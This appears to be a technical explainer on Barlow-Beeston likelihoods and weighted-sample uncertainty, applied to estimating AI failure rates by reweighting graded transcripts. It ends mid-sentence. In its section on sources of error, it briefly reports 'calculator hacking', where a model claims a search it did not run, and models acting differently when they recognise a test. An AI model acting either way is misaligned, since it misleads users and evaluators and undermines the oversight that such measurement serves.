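# Sampling uncertainty in safety rates estimated by reweighting fixed model transcripts: what the Barlow-Beeston method offers and where it fails

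## Reusing a fixed sample: simulated collisions and model transcripts

Reweighting, or importance weighting, uses a sample from one probability distribution to estimate quantities under another. Each item in the sample receives a *weight*, which is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the original one. A weighted average over the existing sample then replaces a plain average over a new one. Particle physicists have long used this technique because simulating collisions is slow. Evaluators of AI language models have adopted it because generating and grading outputs costs money and because the failures they most want to measure are rare.

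Particle physicists and model evaluators often have a finite sample, produced with substantial resources, from one distribution (the *source distribution*) and want an answer for another (the *target distribution*). A physicist may have a large batch of simulated collisions for one setting of a theory and want the prediction for a slightly different setting. An evaluator may have 100,000 graded *transcripts*, each a recorded prompt or conversation with the model's output and a verdict on whether a given failure occurred, and want the failure rate under the mix of uses the model will have after release. Both samples are random, so a second one of the same size would give a somewhat different answer. Reweighting carries that randomness into the result, and uneven weights increase it.

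### How physicists compare simulation with data

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN smashes protons together while detectors record what comes out. One collision with its products is called an *event*. No formula gives the distribution of what a detector should record, so physicists simulate it with a chain of programs. *The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics* (van Beekveld, Bothmann and colleagues, 2026) explains this chain for newcomers. An event generator picks an outcome for the hard collision between two constituents of the protons, adds the radiation that follows, and turns the resulting quarks and gluons into particles that a detector can record. A second program simulates how those particles travel through the detector. The simulation is called Monte Carlo because the programs use random numbers.

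The detector stage, which simulates the detector's response and reconstructs the events, takes more than 75% of total computing time, according to the CMS Collaboration (2024) in *Reweighting simulated events using machine-learning techniques in the CMS experiment*. The collaboration, which runs one of the LHC's large detectors, expects to need 160 billion simulated events a year once an upgraded collider starts around 2030. Disk space is also short, and *Optimal-Transport-Based Cell Resampling for Negative and Pathological Event Weights* (2026) reports that simulated samples already take up more of it than the LHC's real data. So physicists often have fewer simulated events than they would like. In one CMS measurement of top quarks, the limited size of the simulated samples contributed the most to the uncertainty on the top quark's mass parameter. *Efficient Event Generation for High-Multiplicity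 LHC Processes* (2026) predicts that the same limit will affect many more analyses as real data accumulate.

To compare simulation with data, physicists sort both into *bins*, the cells of a histogram, and count. The histogram that simulation predicts for one process is a *template*. Barlow and Beeston (1993), in *Fitting using finite Monte Carlo samples*, the paper whose method is the subject here, take the case of particle decays that could have come from any of several processes. The physicist wants to know in what proportions. If the simulation of process j put aⱼᵢ events in bin i, the predicted count in that bin is

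fᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ aⱼᵢ

where pⱼ scales the template of process j up or down. The physicist adjusts the scales until the predictions agree as well as possible with the real counts.

"As well as possible" needs a definition, because the counts are often tiny. Barlow and Beeston consider events with four measured quantities, each cut into ten intervals. That makes 10,000 bins, and even 50,000 events leave an average of only five per bin. Counts of this kind follow the *Poisson distribution*, which gives the probability of seeing k independent events when the expected number is λ:

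P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

With λ = 3, for instance, the chance of seeing nothing at all is e^(−3), or about 5%.

When the count is known and λ is not, the same formula gives the *likelihood* of each candidate λ, which is the probability of the observed count if that λ were the true value. If a bin contains two events, the likelihood of λ = 2 is 0.27 and that of λ = 5 is 0.08, so λ = 2 explains the count better. *Maximum likelihood* estimation picks the value with the highest likelihood, which here is 2. With many bins, one multiplies their likelihoods together and looks for the scales pⱼ that make the product largest.

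This procedure wrongly treats the templates as exact. A prediction can disagree with the data because the proportions are wrong, because the real count fluctuated, or because the simulated count did. Barlow and Beeston point out that the ordinary fit accounts for the first two causes but ignores the third. The rule of thumb in their day was to simulate ten times as many events as the data contain, which makes the relative noise in a template roughly a third of that in the data, but simulations are often too slow to produce that many.

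Their remedy uses *nuisance parameters*, unknowns that the model must include although nobody wants to measure them. If a simulation puts 5 events in a bin, its average over many runs might well be 4 or 7. Barlow and Beeston treat this average as a separate unknown for each process in each bin, and fit these unknowns along with the proportions.

### How evaluators turn transcripts into a rate

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI forecasts the misbehaviour of a model it has not yet released. OpenAI samples real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another language model then checks every reply for each kind of failure, using a fixed grading prompt for each kind. The failure rate is the share of replies flagged, which OpenAI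 reports per 100,000 turns. After GPT-5.4's release, the rates ranged from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000, depending on the category.

If y is 1 for a transcript with the failure and 0 for one without, the unweighted rate is the average of y. Its uncertainty is usually reported as a *confidence interval*, a range computed by a method that, over repeated samples, would include the true value a stated share of the time, typically 95%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 outputs per query from several models. For a query with ten harmful outputs, the estimated rate is 0.1%, and the standard exact interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. (Their footnote mistakenly gives the upper limit as a tenth of this value.) The share of such intervals that actually contain the true value is their *coverage*. A nominal 95% interval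 with only 70% coverage is worse than no interval, because people will act on it.

Evaluators also compute intervals by resampling. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a paper on making text generation safer, redraws the evaluation prompts at random 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates as the interval. The method is convenient, but a redraw cannot include a failure that never occurred in the original sample.

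The rarer a failure is, the more samples it takes to detect it or measure its rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and calculated that a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. As in the Poisson example, an expected count of 3 leaves a 5% chance of zero. Measuring a failure's rate takes many more samples than seeing it once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculated that it takes about ten million samples to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value.

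Graded samples are expensive, so evaluators want to reuse them when the question changes. If only the definition of failure changes, the evaluator can regrade the old outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proves that one weighted sample gives unbiased estimates for any fixed list of failure definitions. If the distribution changes, the evaluator has to reweight the outputs.

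### The reweighting identity

Let S(x) be the probability of transcript x under the source distribution and T(x) its probability under the target. The rate R that the evaluator wants is the total target probability of all failing transcripts:

R = Σ T(x) y(x)

Multiply and divide each term by S(x):

R = Σ S(x) · [T(x) / S(x)] · y(x)

The ratio in brackets is the weight, w(x) = T(x)/S(x). The right-hand side is an average over the source distribution, so *the target rate is the source average of weight times failure*. That is the whole identity, and it involves no approximation. Given N transcripts from the source, the natural estimate replaces the average over the distribution with the average over the sample:

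R̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ yᵢ

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions with fresh samples it would average out at R.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts, 800 from chat and 200 from coding, and expects deployment to be half chat and half coding. Chat and coding are *strata*, kinds of use with known shares in both source and target. If conversations within each stratum are distributed the same way in the source and target, each transcript's weight is its stratum's target share divided by its source share, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for chat and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for coding. If 4 chat transcripts and 6 coding transcripts fail, the raw failure rate is 10/1,000, or 1%, and the reweighted rate is (4 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5)/1,000, or 1.75%. One more coding failure would raise the reweighted rate by 0.25 percentage points, compared with about 0.06 for one more chat failure.

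The weighted total in this case is 17.5, which is not a count. Standard intervals for a failure rate assume that every trial contributes either 0 or 1, but weighted outcomes do not follow that distribution, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes. The error bar for a weighted rate therefore has to be calculated differently.

Physicists apply the same identity to simulated events, weighting each one by its density under the new theory divided by its density under the old one. This can save a lot of computation, because the detector simulation runs only once. Glüsenkamp (2019), in *A unified perspective on modified Poisson likelihoods for limited Monte Carlo data*, writes the prediction for a bin as the sum of the weights of the events in it. Van Beekveld and colleagues describe multiple weights per event as standard practice for several kinds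 of theoretical variation. Pabst, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting Underlying Event and Colour Reconnection parameter variations in Sherpa*, extended the practice to parameters of the parts of a collision that are harder to calculate.

### When the identity holds

One of the identity's two conditions is that the source must be able to produce every failure that the target can produce. Kim and colleagues state this as S(x) > 0 for every failure x that has nonzero probability under the target. Angell and colleagues require the source to be able to produce every output of the target, but the weaker condition is enough for estimating a failure rate because harmless transcripts add nothing to the sum. If the source can never produce a particular failure, the estimate leaves it out, and reweighting can't correct the omission.

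A probability above zero guarantees little in a finite sample. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned a small open model to write secure code, drew 1,024 outputs from an altered version that fails much more often, and reweighted its failures to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate. On one task, the altered version's failures included none of the failing programs that the fine-tuned model wrote in a direct count. The weighted estimate was 1.3% of the directly counted rate, and its narrow 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of that rate. In practice, reliable estimates depend on *overlap*, how well the source reaches the regions where the target distribution lies, and a sample can have very little overlap while meeting the formal condition.

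The other condition is that the weights are known. In the chat-and-coding case, they follow from usage shares. When source and target are two different models, they come from the probabilities that each model assigns to the same text. Often neither the shares nor the probabilities are known exactly. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026), which deals with the same problem for maps, writes the deployment error as a weighted average that requires the density ratio, then instead uses weights that reproduce a few known totals of the target.

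### Three ways to be wrong

A reweighted rate can be wrong because of sampling error, incorrect weights, or transcripts that don't represent deployment. Distinguishing these matters because a larger sample reduces only the first.

Sampling error arises because chance determines which transcripts are in the sample. One sample might have six coding failures where another would have had four. The error shrinks as N grows, at a rate that depends on the weights.

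Wrong weights shift the estimate for every N. An unweighted sample can have the same problem, because leaving it unweighted sets every weight to 1. Williams and colleagues used unweighted conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, then measured the resulting error by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from both periods. The change in conversations alone would have made their worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

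Unrealistic transcripts caused larger errors. The largest forecast error in the same study was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences between their test setup and the live product. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a detector model labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with about 5% of real traffic. Reweighting also can't correct grading mistakes, which give a transcript the wrong y. A similar problem occurs in physics, where van Beekveld and colleagues warn that switching between two models of how quarks form particles can change which particles appear at all, in which case new events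 must be simulated.

The Barlow-Beeston method accounts for sampling error but not for wrong weights or unrealistic transcripts. Its interval can therefore reflect the sampling error correctly and still miss the deployment rate by a factor of twenty.

Even for sampling error, Barlow and Beeston warned that weighting works satisfactorily only if the weights "do not differ very much", because fluctuations in a few heavily weighted events will swamp the information in all the others. Small corrections to a physics simulation usually meet this condition, but estimates of rare failures often don't. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest skewing the sample towards conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the skew with weights, which may differ widely.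 The question is whether error bars designed for mildly uneven weights still contain the true rate as often as they should when a few transcripts carry most of the total weight.

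## One unknown expectation for each bin: the Barlow-Beeston likelihood

Barlow and Beeston derived their likelihood for simulated events that all carry the same weight, and the versions for unequal weights build on that case. They start from the ordinary binned fit, in which the predicted count in bin i is fᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ aⱼᵢ. If dᵢ is the number of real events in the bin, the physicist looks for the scales pⱼ that maximise

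ln L = Σᵢ (dᵢ ln fᵢ − fᵢ)

This is the logarithm of the product of Poisson probabilities, without the terms that don't depend on the scales. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the maximum in the same place.

Barlow and Beeston call pⱼ the *strength* of source j, where a source is one of the simulated processes. It is the number of real events from that source divided by the number of simulated ones, or how many real events each simulated event represents. If a source makes up a third of 1,000 real events, its strength is 0.33 if 1,000 events are simulated from it and 3.3 if 100 are. One extra simulated event in a bin raises the prediction there by pⱼ, even if the event is there only by chance.

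### The full likelihood

Let Aⱼᵢ be the unknown expected count of source j in bin i, its average over many simulation runs. The prediction for the real data should use it in place of the simulated count:

fᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ Aⱼᵢ

The simulated count aⱼᵢ then becomes a measurement of Aⱼᵢ, in the same way that the real count dᵢ is a measurement of fᵢ. Strictly, aⱼᵢ follows a binomial distribution, because the total number of simulated events is fixed, but the Poisson distribution is a good approximation when each bin holds a small part of the sample. Real and simulated events fluctuate independently, so their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add:

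ln L = Σᵢ (dᵢ ln fᵢ − fᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ (aⱼᵢ ln Aⱼᵢ − Aⱼᵢ)

The second sum penalizes moving an expectation away from the simulated count. With 5 simulated events, the penalty is zero at A = 5. Raising A to 7.5 lowers this part of the log-likelihood by 0.47, and raising it to 10 lowers it by 1.53. The fit moves A away from 5 when doing so improves the log-likelihood of the real data by more than the penalty.

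With J sources and B bins, there are J strengths and J × B expectations, so there are J(B + 1) unknowns. Two sources in 100 bins give 202 unknowns. Four sources in the 10,000-bin case from Barlow and Beeston's introduction would give 40,004, far too many for a general-purpose fitting program.

### Reducing the problem to one equation per bin

At the maximum, the derivative of ln L with respect to each Aⱼᵢ is zero:

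pⱼ (dᵢ/fᵢ − 1) + aⱼᵢ/Aⱼᵢ − 1 = 0

The source index j appears in pⱼ, aⱼᵢ and Aⱼᵢ, but the ratio dᵢ/fᵢ is the same for every source in the bin. Barlow and Beeston therefore define

tᵢ = 1 − dᵢ/fᵢ

which is zero when the prediction matches the data, negative when the data exceed it and positive when they fall short. Substituting it gives

Aⱼᵢ = aⱼᵢ / (1 + pⱼ tᵢ)

So once tᵢ is known, it fixes the expectations of all the sources in the bin. To find it, rearrange its definition as fᵢ = dᵢ/(1 − tᵢ) and write out fᵢ with the new expression for the expectations:

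dᵢ / (1 − tᵢ) = Σⱼ pⱼ aⱼᵢ / (1 + pⱼ tᵢ)

This is one equation in one unknown. If the bin has no real events, tᵢ is 1. Otherwise tᵢ must lie between −1/p and 1, where p is the largest strength, because outside that range some expectation or the prediction would be negative. As tᵢ increases within this range, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they cross exactly once.

If two sources have strengths 0.8 and 0.2, and each has 5 simulated events in a bin, the ordinary prediction is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5. If the bin has 5 real events, t is zero and both expectations stay at 5. If it has 10, t ≈ −0.41. The stronger source's expectation rises from 5 to 7.5, the weaker one's rises only to 5.5, and the prediction rises to 7.1. The fit attributes part of the surplus to a low fluctuation in the simulation and the rest to a high fluctuation in the data. The stronger source's expectation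 changes more because each unit added to it raises the prediction more.

For any trial set of strengths, each bin's equation can be solved separately. The program does this by Newton's method, starting from t = 0, and then computes ln L. A minimiser such as MINUIT, the standard one in particle physics, varies only the J strengths. Successive trials differ so little that one Newton step per bin is usually enough. For the error bars, Barlow and Beeston vary a strength around its best value until ln L has dropped by a set amount, 0.5 for the usual one-standard-deviation error on a single strength. Because the fit readjusts the expectations at every step, the error bar includes the uncertainty of the templates.

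The algebra also shows that, at the maximum,

Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ for every source j

The fit can change a template's shape but not its total, so the fitted contributions of all the sources add up to exactly the number of real events.

### When a source has no simulated events in a bin

The formula Aⱼᵢ = aⱼᵢ/(1 + pⱼtᵢ) seems to give an expectation of zero whenever the simulated count is zero. That can't be right in general, because a source that averages one event per run in a bin produces none there in 37% of runs.

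Suppose source k has no simulated events in bin i. Its part of the penalty is then just −Aₖᵢ, so every unit of expectation costs one unit of log-likelihood. In return, it adds pₖ events to the prediction. The likelihood as a function of Aₖᵢ either falls all the way from zero, in which case the best value is zero, or rises to a maximum first. At such a maximum, the derivative condition becomes

tᵢ = −1/pₖ

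If several sources are empty in the same bin and their strengths differ, at most one of them can satisfy this, and it is the strongest, which adds the most predicted events for the same cost. The sources that do have events there must also have smaller strengths, because otherwise 1 + pⱼtᵢ would be zero or negative and so would their expectations be. Hence the rule: *a source with no simulated events in a bin can have a non-zero expectation there only if it has the largest strength of all the sources*. Solving for the value gives

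Aₖᵢ = dᵢ/(1 + pₖ) − Σ pⱼ aⱼᵢ/(pₖ − pⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other sources. If the result is negative, the expectation is zero.

Barlow and Beeston illustrate both outcomes with 5 real events and strengths of 0.8 and 0.2. When the weaker source has no simulated events in the bin and the stronger has 5, the weaker source's expectation stays at zero and the stronger's rises to about 5.6. When the stronger source has none and the weaker has 5, the weaker source would have to account for all 5 real events, but at a strength of 0.2 its simulated events predict only one. The formula then gives the stronger source an expectation of 5/1.8 − 1/0.6, or about 1.1, and the weaker source's expectation rises to 6.7.

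A rare process with a very small simulation can have the largest strength, even when a more common process has a huge simulation. The rare process's empty bins are then the ones that need this treatment.

### The 1993 test

Barlow and Beeston compared four methods on artificial data for which they knew the true proportion of events from each source. Each data set had 1,000 events, a third from one source and two thirds from the other, with two measured quantities per event. Events from the first source became more common as either quantity increased. Events from the second became more common as the first quantity increased and less common as the second increased. For each setting, they generated 500 sets of data and simulation and fitted them all.

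Two of the methods were least-squares fits, which minimise squared differences divided by an assumed variance. The simple version uses only the data's variance, and the adjusted version adds the simulation's. The other two methods used the ordinary likelihood and the new one. This table gives the average fitted share of the first source, whose true value is 0.333, with the spread (root-mean-square deviation from the average) in brackets.

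| Method | 10,000 simulated events per source, 25 bins | 1,000 per source, 25 bins | 1,000 per source, 100 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple least squares | 0.329 (0.057) | 0.343 (0.065) | 0.362 (0.075) |
| Adjusted least squares | 0.332 (0.057) | 0.329 (0.072) | 0.294 (0.093) |
| Ordinary likelihood | 0.333 (0.052) | 0.350 (0.060) | 0.390 (0.053) |
| Barlow-Beeston likelihood | 0.331 (0.053) | 0.330 (0.068) | 0.335 (0.080) |

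With ten times as many simulated events as real ones, the choice of likelihood hardly matters. With equal numbers in 100 bins, which leaves about ten simulated events per source in each bin, only the new likelihood is right on average. The ordinary one averages 0.390 over 500 trials. The spread between trials is 0.053, so the standard error of that average is about 0.002, and chance can't explain its difference from the true value.

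The ordinary fit's estimates vary less around their own average, with a spread of 0.053 against 0.080 for the new method, but that average differs from the true share. Barlow and Beeston argue that the ordinary fit does no better when one measures distance from the true share, and on their figures the two are about equal, at 0.078 for the ordinary likelihood and 0.080 for the new one. So the new method doesn't get much closer to the truth in a typical trial, but it does fix the error bar. More than half of the ordinary fit's mean squared error comes from a constant shift, which its error bar leaves out because the fit treats its templates as exact. If its estimates follow a bell curve and it reports an error of 0.053 each time, its one-standard-deviation interval would contain the true share in about 45% of trials, not the intended 68%.

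Barlow and Beeston point out that subtracting the shift afterwards does not solve the problem, because one can only learn its size by simulation. Going from 25 bins to 100 with the same events raised the ordinary fit's bias from 0.017 to 0.057 but reduced its spread, so a physicist who chose the binning with the smallest spread would have chosen the one with the larger bias.

A simplified least-squares fit shows where the bias comes from. Let P be the true share of the first source, D the summed squared difference between the two true template shapes, and V the summed noise variance in each template. If the fit ignores the noise, its estimate of the share averages roughly

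(P·D + V) / (D + 2V)

Without noise, this equals P. As the noise grows, it approaches one half whatever the data, because templates that are mostly noise don't distinguish the two sources. The fit therefore overestimates a true share of one third.

### Conway's simplification: one factor per bin

Barlow and Beeston reported that their method worked with MINUIT on test problems, but Conway (2011), in *Incorporating Nuisance Parameters in Likelihoods for Multisource Spectra*, had more trouble. An iterative solver stops when its answer is close enough, and a tiny change in the strengths can make it stop one step earlier or later, which makes ln L jump slightly. MINUIT estimates curvature from small differences in ln L, so a small jump can make that estimate meaningless and send the fit to wild values. Conway found no remedy "short of rewriting MINUIT".

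Conway's way round it starts from the observation that the real data in a bin depend only on the total prediction, so what matters is the total's uncertainty. One factor β per bin, which multiplies the whole prediction, can represent that. Let n be the number of real events in the bin, ν the total prediction before any adjustment, and δ the prediction's relative uncertainty from finite simulation. If β has a Gaussian constraint with mean 1 and width δ, the bin contributes

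−ln L = −n ln(βν) + βν + (β − 1)²/(2δ²)

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by βδ² gives a quadratic equation:

β² + (νδ² − 1)β − nδ² = 0

Its larger root is the answer. There is no iteration, so there are no jumps.

A Poisson constraint leads to an even simpler result. Suppose that the prediction in the bin rests on m simulated events, and treat m as a Poisson count with expectation βm. The terms that depend on β are then (n + m) ln β − β(ν + m), and the maximum is at

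β = (n + m) / (ν + m)

The numerator is the number of events observed, real and simulated together, and the denominator is the number expected before the adjustment.

In a bin with n = 16 real events, a prediction of ν = 10 and m = 20 simulated events, the Poisson form gives β = 36/30 = 1.20 and an adjusted prediction of 12.0. For the Gaussian form, the relative uncertainty of 20 events is 1/√20, so δ² = 0.05. The equation is then β² − 0.5β − 0.8 = 0, which gives β = 1.18 and an adjusted prediction of 11.8. With 2,000 simulated events and the same initial prediction, the Poisson factor would be 1.003, and the fit would attribute nearly all of the surplus to chance variation in the real count or to wrong strengths. With only two simulated events, the factor would be 1.5 and the adjusted prediction would be 15, close to the observed 16.

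The two constraints differ more when the counts are small. If n = 0, ν = 10 and m = 10, the Gaussian form gives β = 0, which implies that the simulation could not produce any events in this bin, although it produced ten. The Poisson form gives β = 0.5. Conway mentions a log-normal constraint as another way to keep β from reaching zero.

For very sparse bins, Conway advises simulating more events or merging bins until each has some minimum content. The merging rule must not depend on the real data, or the analyst could shape the result by choosing bins. No bin with real events can have a predicted count of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

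### What one factor can't do

Conway's form scales all the sources in a bin by the same factor. The full method can adjust each source separately, so when the simulation of a small signal is noisy and that of a large background is precise, it can change the signal and leave the background nearly unchanged.

*Template fits*, a tutorial for iminuit, a Python interface to MINUIT, gives an example of what this does to a fit. It uses one artificial data set with an expected 750 background and 250 signal events across 15 bins, and templates with only about 100 simulated events each.

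| Treatment of the templates | Background | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact templates | 761 ± 31 | 193 ± 19 |
| Full Barlow-Beeston likelihood | 796 ± 47 | 187 ± 40 |
| One factor per bin, Gaussian constraint | 858 ± 108 | 185 ± 44 |
| One factor per bin, Poisson constraint | 762 ± 90 | 194 ± 43 |

Ignoring the templates' uncertainty puts the signal three error bars below its true expectation. The other three rows give the signal a plausible error of about 40. For the background, though, the one-factor errors are roughly twice as large as the full method's, because the one-factor form doesn't preserve the templates' totals. The correlations that the tutorial prints give an error of 31 on the sum of signal and background in the full fit, as expected for about 980 real events. With the Gaussian factors it is 102, because all the factors can rise together and the yields can fall to compensate.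 The one-factor form therefore isn't always a harmless approximation, though one data set can't show which method is better on average.

One version of the tutorial's full fit uses a second minimiser to find the bin expectations at every step, which is the kind of nesting that caused Conway's numerical problem with MINUIT. The tutorial's code passes MINUIT the limited precision of the inner result, and the fit converges to the same answer as before, but it takes more than ten times as long as giving MINUIT all 32 unknowns at once. Solving Barlow and Beeston's one equation per bin is a much faster inner step. *TFractionFitter Class Reference* documents a fitter based on their 1993 method in ROOT, the data-analysis software that CERN maintains.

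### Both forms in ROOT

Another ROOT example, *rf709_BarlowBeeston.py* (Shende and Hageboeck, 2021), compares the full form with the short form. It generates 50 signal events from a bell curve and 1,000 background events spread evenly over 25 bins. The signal template also has 50 events, which makes it very noisy, while the background template has 10,000.

The program fits the data three times. The first fit uses the templates as they are. In the second, each non-empty bin of each template has its own factor that multiplies the simulated count. This factor represents Aⱼᵢ/aⱼᵢ. A separate constraint object multiplies the likelihood by one Poisson term per factor. The background has 25 factors and the signal has 5, because all the simulated signal events fall in five bins. For the third fit, the program passes the signal template's factors as an argument when it builds the background template,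 so that both templates share one factor per bin.

ROOT's *rf709_BarlowBeeston.py File Reference* gives a signal scale of 0.834 ± 0.190 with exact templates, 0.851 ± 0.236 with separate factors and 0.834 ± 0.203 with shared factors. The program multiplies these scales by the bin width of 1.6, so they correspond to 67 ± 15, 68 ± 19 and 67 ± 16 signal events. The true number is 50, so all three are about one error bar too high.

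The smaller error on the signal with shared factors is not a real gain in precision, because the code constrains those factors too tightly. The constraint in ROOT's *RooHistConstraint.cxx* adds up the raw simulated counts of all the templates in a bin, without regard to their strengths. In the bin at the peak, 18 signal and 382 background events make 400, and a Poisson count of 400 has a relative uncertainty of 5%. But in this fit, one simulated signal event stands for about 1.3 real events, and one background event for only about 0.1. The 18 signal events therefore supply nearly all the noise, and the uncertainty of the prediction is about 10%, so the shared factor is only about half as free to move as it should be.

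HistFactory, a widely used tool for building LHC likelihoods, avoids this. As a developer explains in the forum thread *How does the lite Beeston-Barlow method implemented in HistFactory work?*, it starts from templates that the user has already scaled to the expected yields and adds their uncertainties in quadrature. The tightness of the constraint is 1/δ², the number of equally weighted simulated events that would have relative uncertainty δ. HistFactory calculates this number once and holds it fixed, so the constraint becomes inaccurate if the fit moves the strengths far from their starting values.

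ROOT's example also skips a template's empty bins, which amounts to setting their expectations to zero. Under the 1993 rule, these expectations could be non-zero here because the signal has the larger strength. A typical bin with about 39 predicted background events would need more than 73 real events before the rule made any difference. Skipping the empty bins could matter with fewer background events or a larger signal strength.

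The CMS Collaboration's fitting tool chooses between the forms automatically. According to CMS's *Automatic statistical uncertainties*, it computes the effective number of events behind the total background prediction in each bin. Above a threshold, where the simulation is plentiful and the approximation is safest, it uses the short form, with one Gaussian factor for the bin. At or below the threshold, it gives each process its own factor, with a Poisson constraint if that process has few effective events.

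### Replacing independent bins with smooth curves

Both forms let each bin fluctuate independently of its neighbours, as simulated counts do. But physicists usually know that the true distribution is smooth, and neither form uses this knowledge. If a bin has 3 simulated events and its neighbours have 9 and 10, its expectation is probably well above 3.

In *Gaussian Process Eigenmodes for Statistical and Systematic Uncertainties in Template Fits*, Croft (2026) proposes using this knowledge. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar values, and a length scale sets the distance over which they stay similar. Croft fits one to the logarithm of the simulated rate, which gives a smooth template and a matrix describing how its errors in different bins vary together. Croft then splits that matrix into *eigenmodes*, which are independent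 patterns of distortion, and keeps the ones that account for the most uncertainty. The final fit adjusts the amplitude of each of these patterns instead of a factor for each bin.

As the length scale shrinks to zero and the prior on the size of the variations becomes very weak, each pattern shrinks to a single bin and the method becomes Barlow-Beeston with Gaussian constraints. For any other length scale, Croft proves that the template's variance in each bin is no larger than under Barlow-Beeston. The proof assumes smoothness, so it doesn't cover the error from smoothing away a real feature.

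Croft tested the method on an artificial measurement with three backgrounds, 40 bins and four systematic uncertainties. The standard fit needed 44 nuisance parameters, while six eigenmodes captured 95% of the variance. Over 2,000 simulated experiments at each of four signal strengths, the average error was at most 0.005 for the new fit and about −0.04 for the standard fit. About 9% of the standard fits failed to converge.

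The simulation in this test was ten times the size of the data. Croft concludes that bin-by-bin fitting is still better when simulated events are scarce. The smooth template takes its shape from the simulation alone, and the real data can then adjust it only along the chosen patterns, so a smoothing error that resembles the signal carries over into the estimate. The Barlow-Beeston fit lets the real data correct the template in every bin, and Croft shows that, for large samples, it reaches the smallest variance possible without assuming smoothness.

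The same analysis puts a number on the old rule of thumb about simulating ten times as many events as the data contain. Suppose the signal's shape is exact and only the background comes from simulation, with τ times as many simulated events as real ones. A bin with g expected background events then has variance g from the data and g/τ from the template. Compared with a perfectly known background, the fraction of information about a small signal that survives is

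τ / (1 + τ)

This is 91% for τ = 10, 71% for τ = 2.5 and 50% for τ = 1. It is reasonable to stop at a simulation ten times the size of the data, since even an infinite one would recover only the remaining 9%.

Smoothing also needs bins with a natural order, such as intervals of mass or energy. Failure categories in an AI evaluation have no such order, and the rate of one failure is little help in estimating the rate of the next one in the list. An independent unknown for each bin is therefore the more natural starting point for graded transcripts.

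## Unequal weights: effective counts and the likelihoods built on them

When every simulated event in a bin has the same weight, the bin's total is a count multiplied by a constant, and the likelihood only has to model the count. Reweighting usually gives the events different weights. A total of 20 might then come from ten events of weight 2, or from nine events of weight 1 and one of weight 11. The second total is much less reliable, because it would have been 9 without the event of weight 11. The likelihoods physicists have proposed for weighted simulation vary mainly in how they represent this difference in reliability.

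### A random number of random weights

If a physicist repeated the whole simulation many times with the same settings, the number N of events in a bin would vary between runs, and so would their weights. The bin's total is

Z = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_N

If N follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and the weights are independent draws from a single distribution, then Z follows a *compound Poisson distribution*. Bohm and Zech (2013), in *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications*, point out that insurance models also use this distribution, where both the number of car accidents in a year and the cost of each one are random.

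The mean of Z is the mean number of events times the mean weight, μE[W]. Its variance has two parts. The randomness of the individual weights contributes μVar[W]. The randomness of their number contributes μE[W]², because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. Since Var[W] = E[W²] − E[W]², the parts add up to

Var[Z] = μVar[W] + μE[W]² = μE[W²]

μ and E[W²] are unknown, but we can estimate μ by the observed number N and E[W²] by the average squared weight, (1/N)Σw². The product of these estimates is Σw², so *the sum of the squared weights estimates the variance of the sum of the weights*.

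The same result follows from sorting the events by weight. Bohm and Zech show that the events of each weight form an independent Poisson process. If λ events of weight w are expected, they add wλ to the mean of the weighted total and w²λ to its variance. If one such event is observed, the estimate of λ is 1, so the event adds w to the total and w² to the estimated variance. An event of weight 11 therefore adds 11 times as much to the total as an event of weight 1, but 121 times as much to the estimated variance.

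The derivation requires the weights to have finite variance, which may not hold if they are very heavy-tailed. It also requires independent events, an assumption that is more fragile for transcripts than for collisions because transcripts that start from the same prompt will often have similar weights and fail together.

### The effective number of events

The relative error of a weighted total is √(Σw²)/Σw. For n events of equal weight it would be 1/√n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of events*:

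n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

*Analysis of distorted measurements* (2016) explains it as the number of unweighted events with the same statistical significance as the weighted ones. For the two bins above, the figures are:

| | Ten events of weight 2 | Nine of weight 1, one of weight 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of weights | 20 | 20 |
| Sum of squared weights | 40 | 130 |
| Error on the sum | 6.3 | 11.4 |
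| Relative error | 32% | 57% |
| Effective number of events | 10 | 3.1 |

In the uneven bin, the heavy event accounts for 121 of the 130 units of variance. Suppose the simulation averages one such event per run, along with nine light ones. Then 37% of runs would contain no heavy event and give a total of around 9, 37% would contain one and give around 20, and the remaining 26% would contain at least two and give around 31 or more. An error of 11.4 describes the size of this variation reasonably well, but a bell curve centred on 20 would fit its shape poorly.

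The effective number can also be written in terms of the spread of the weights. If c is their standard deviation divided by their mean, then

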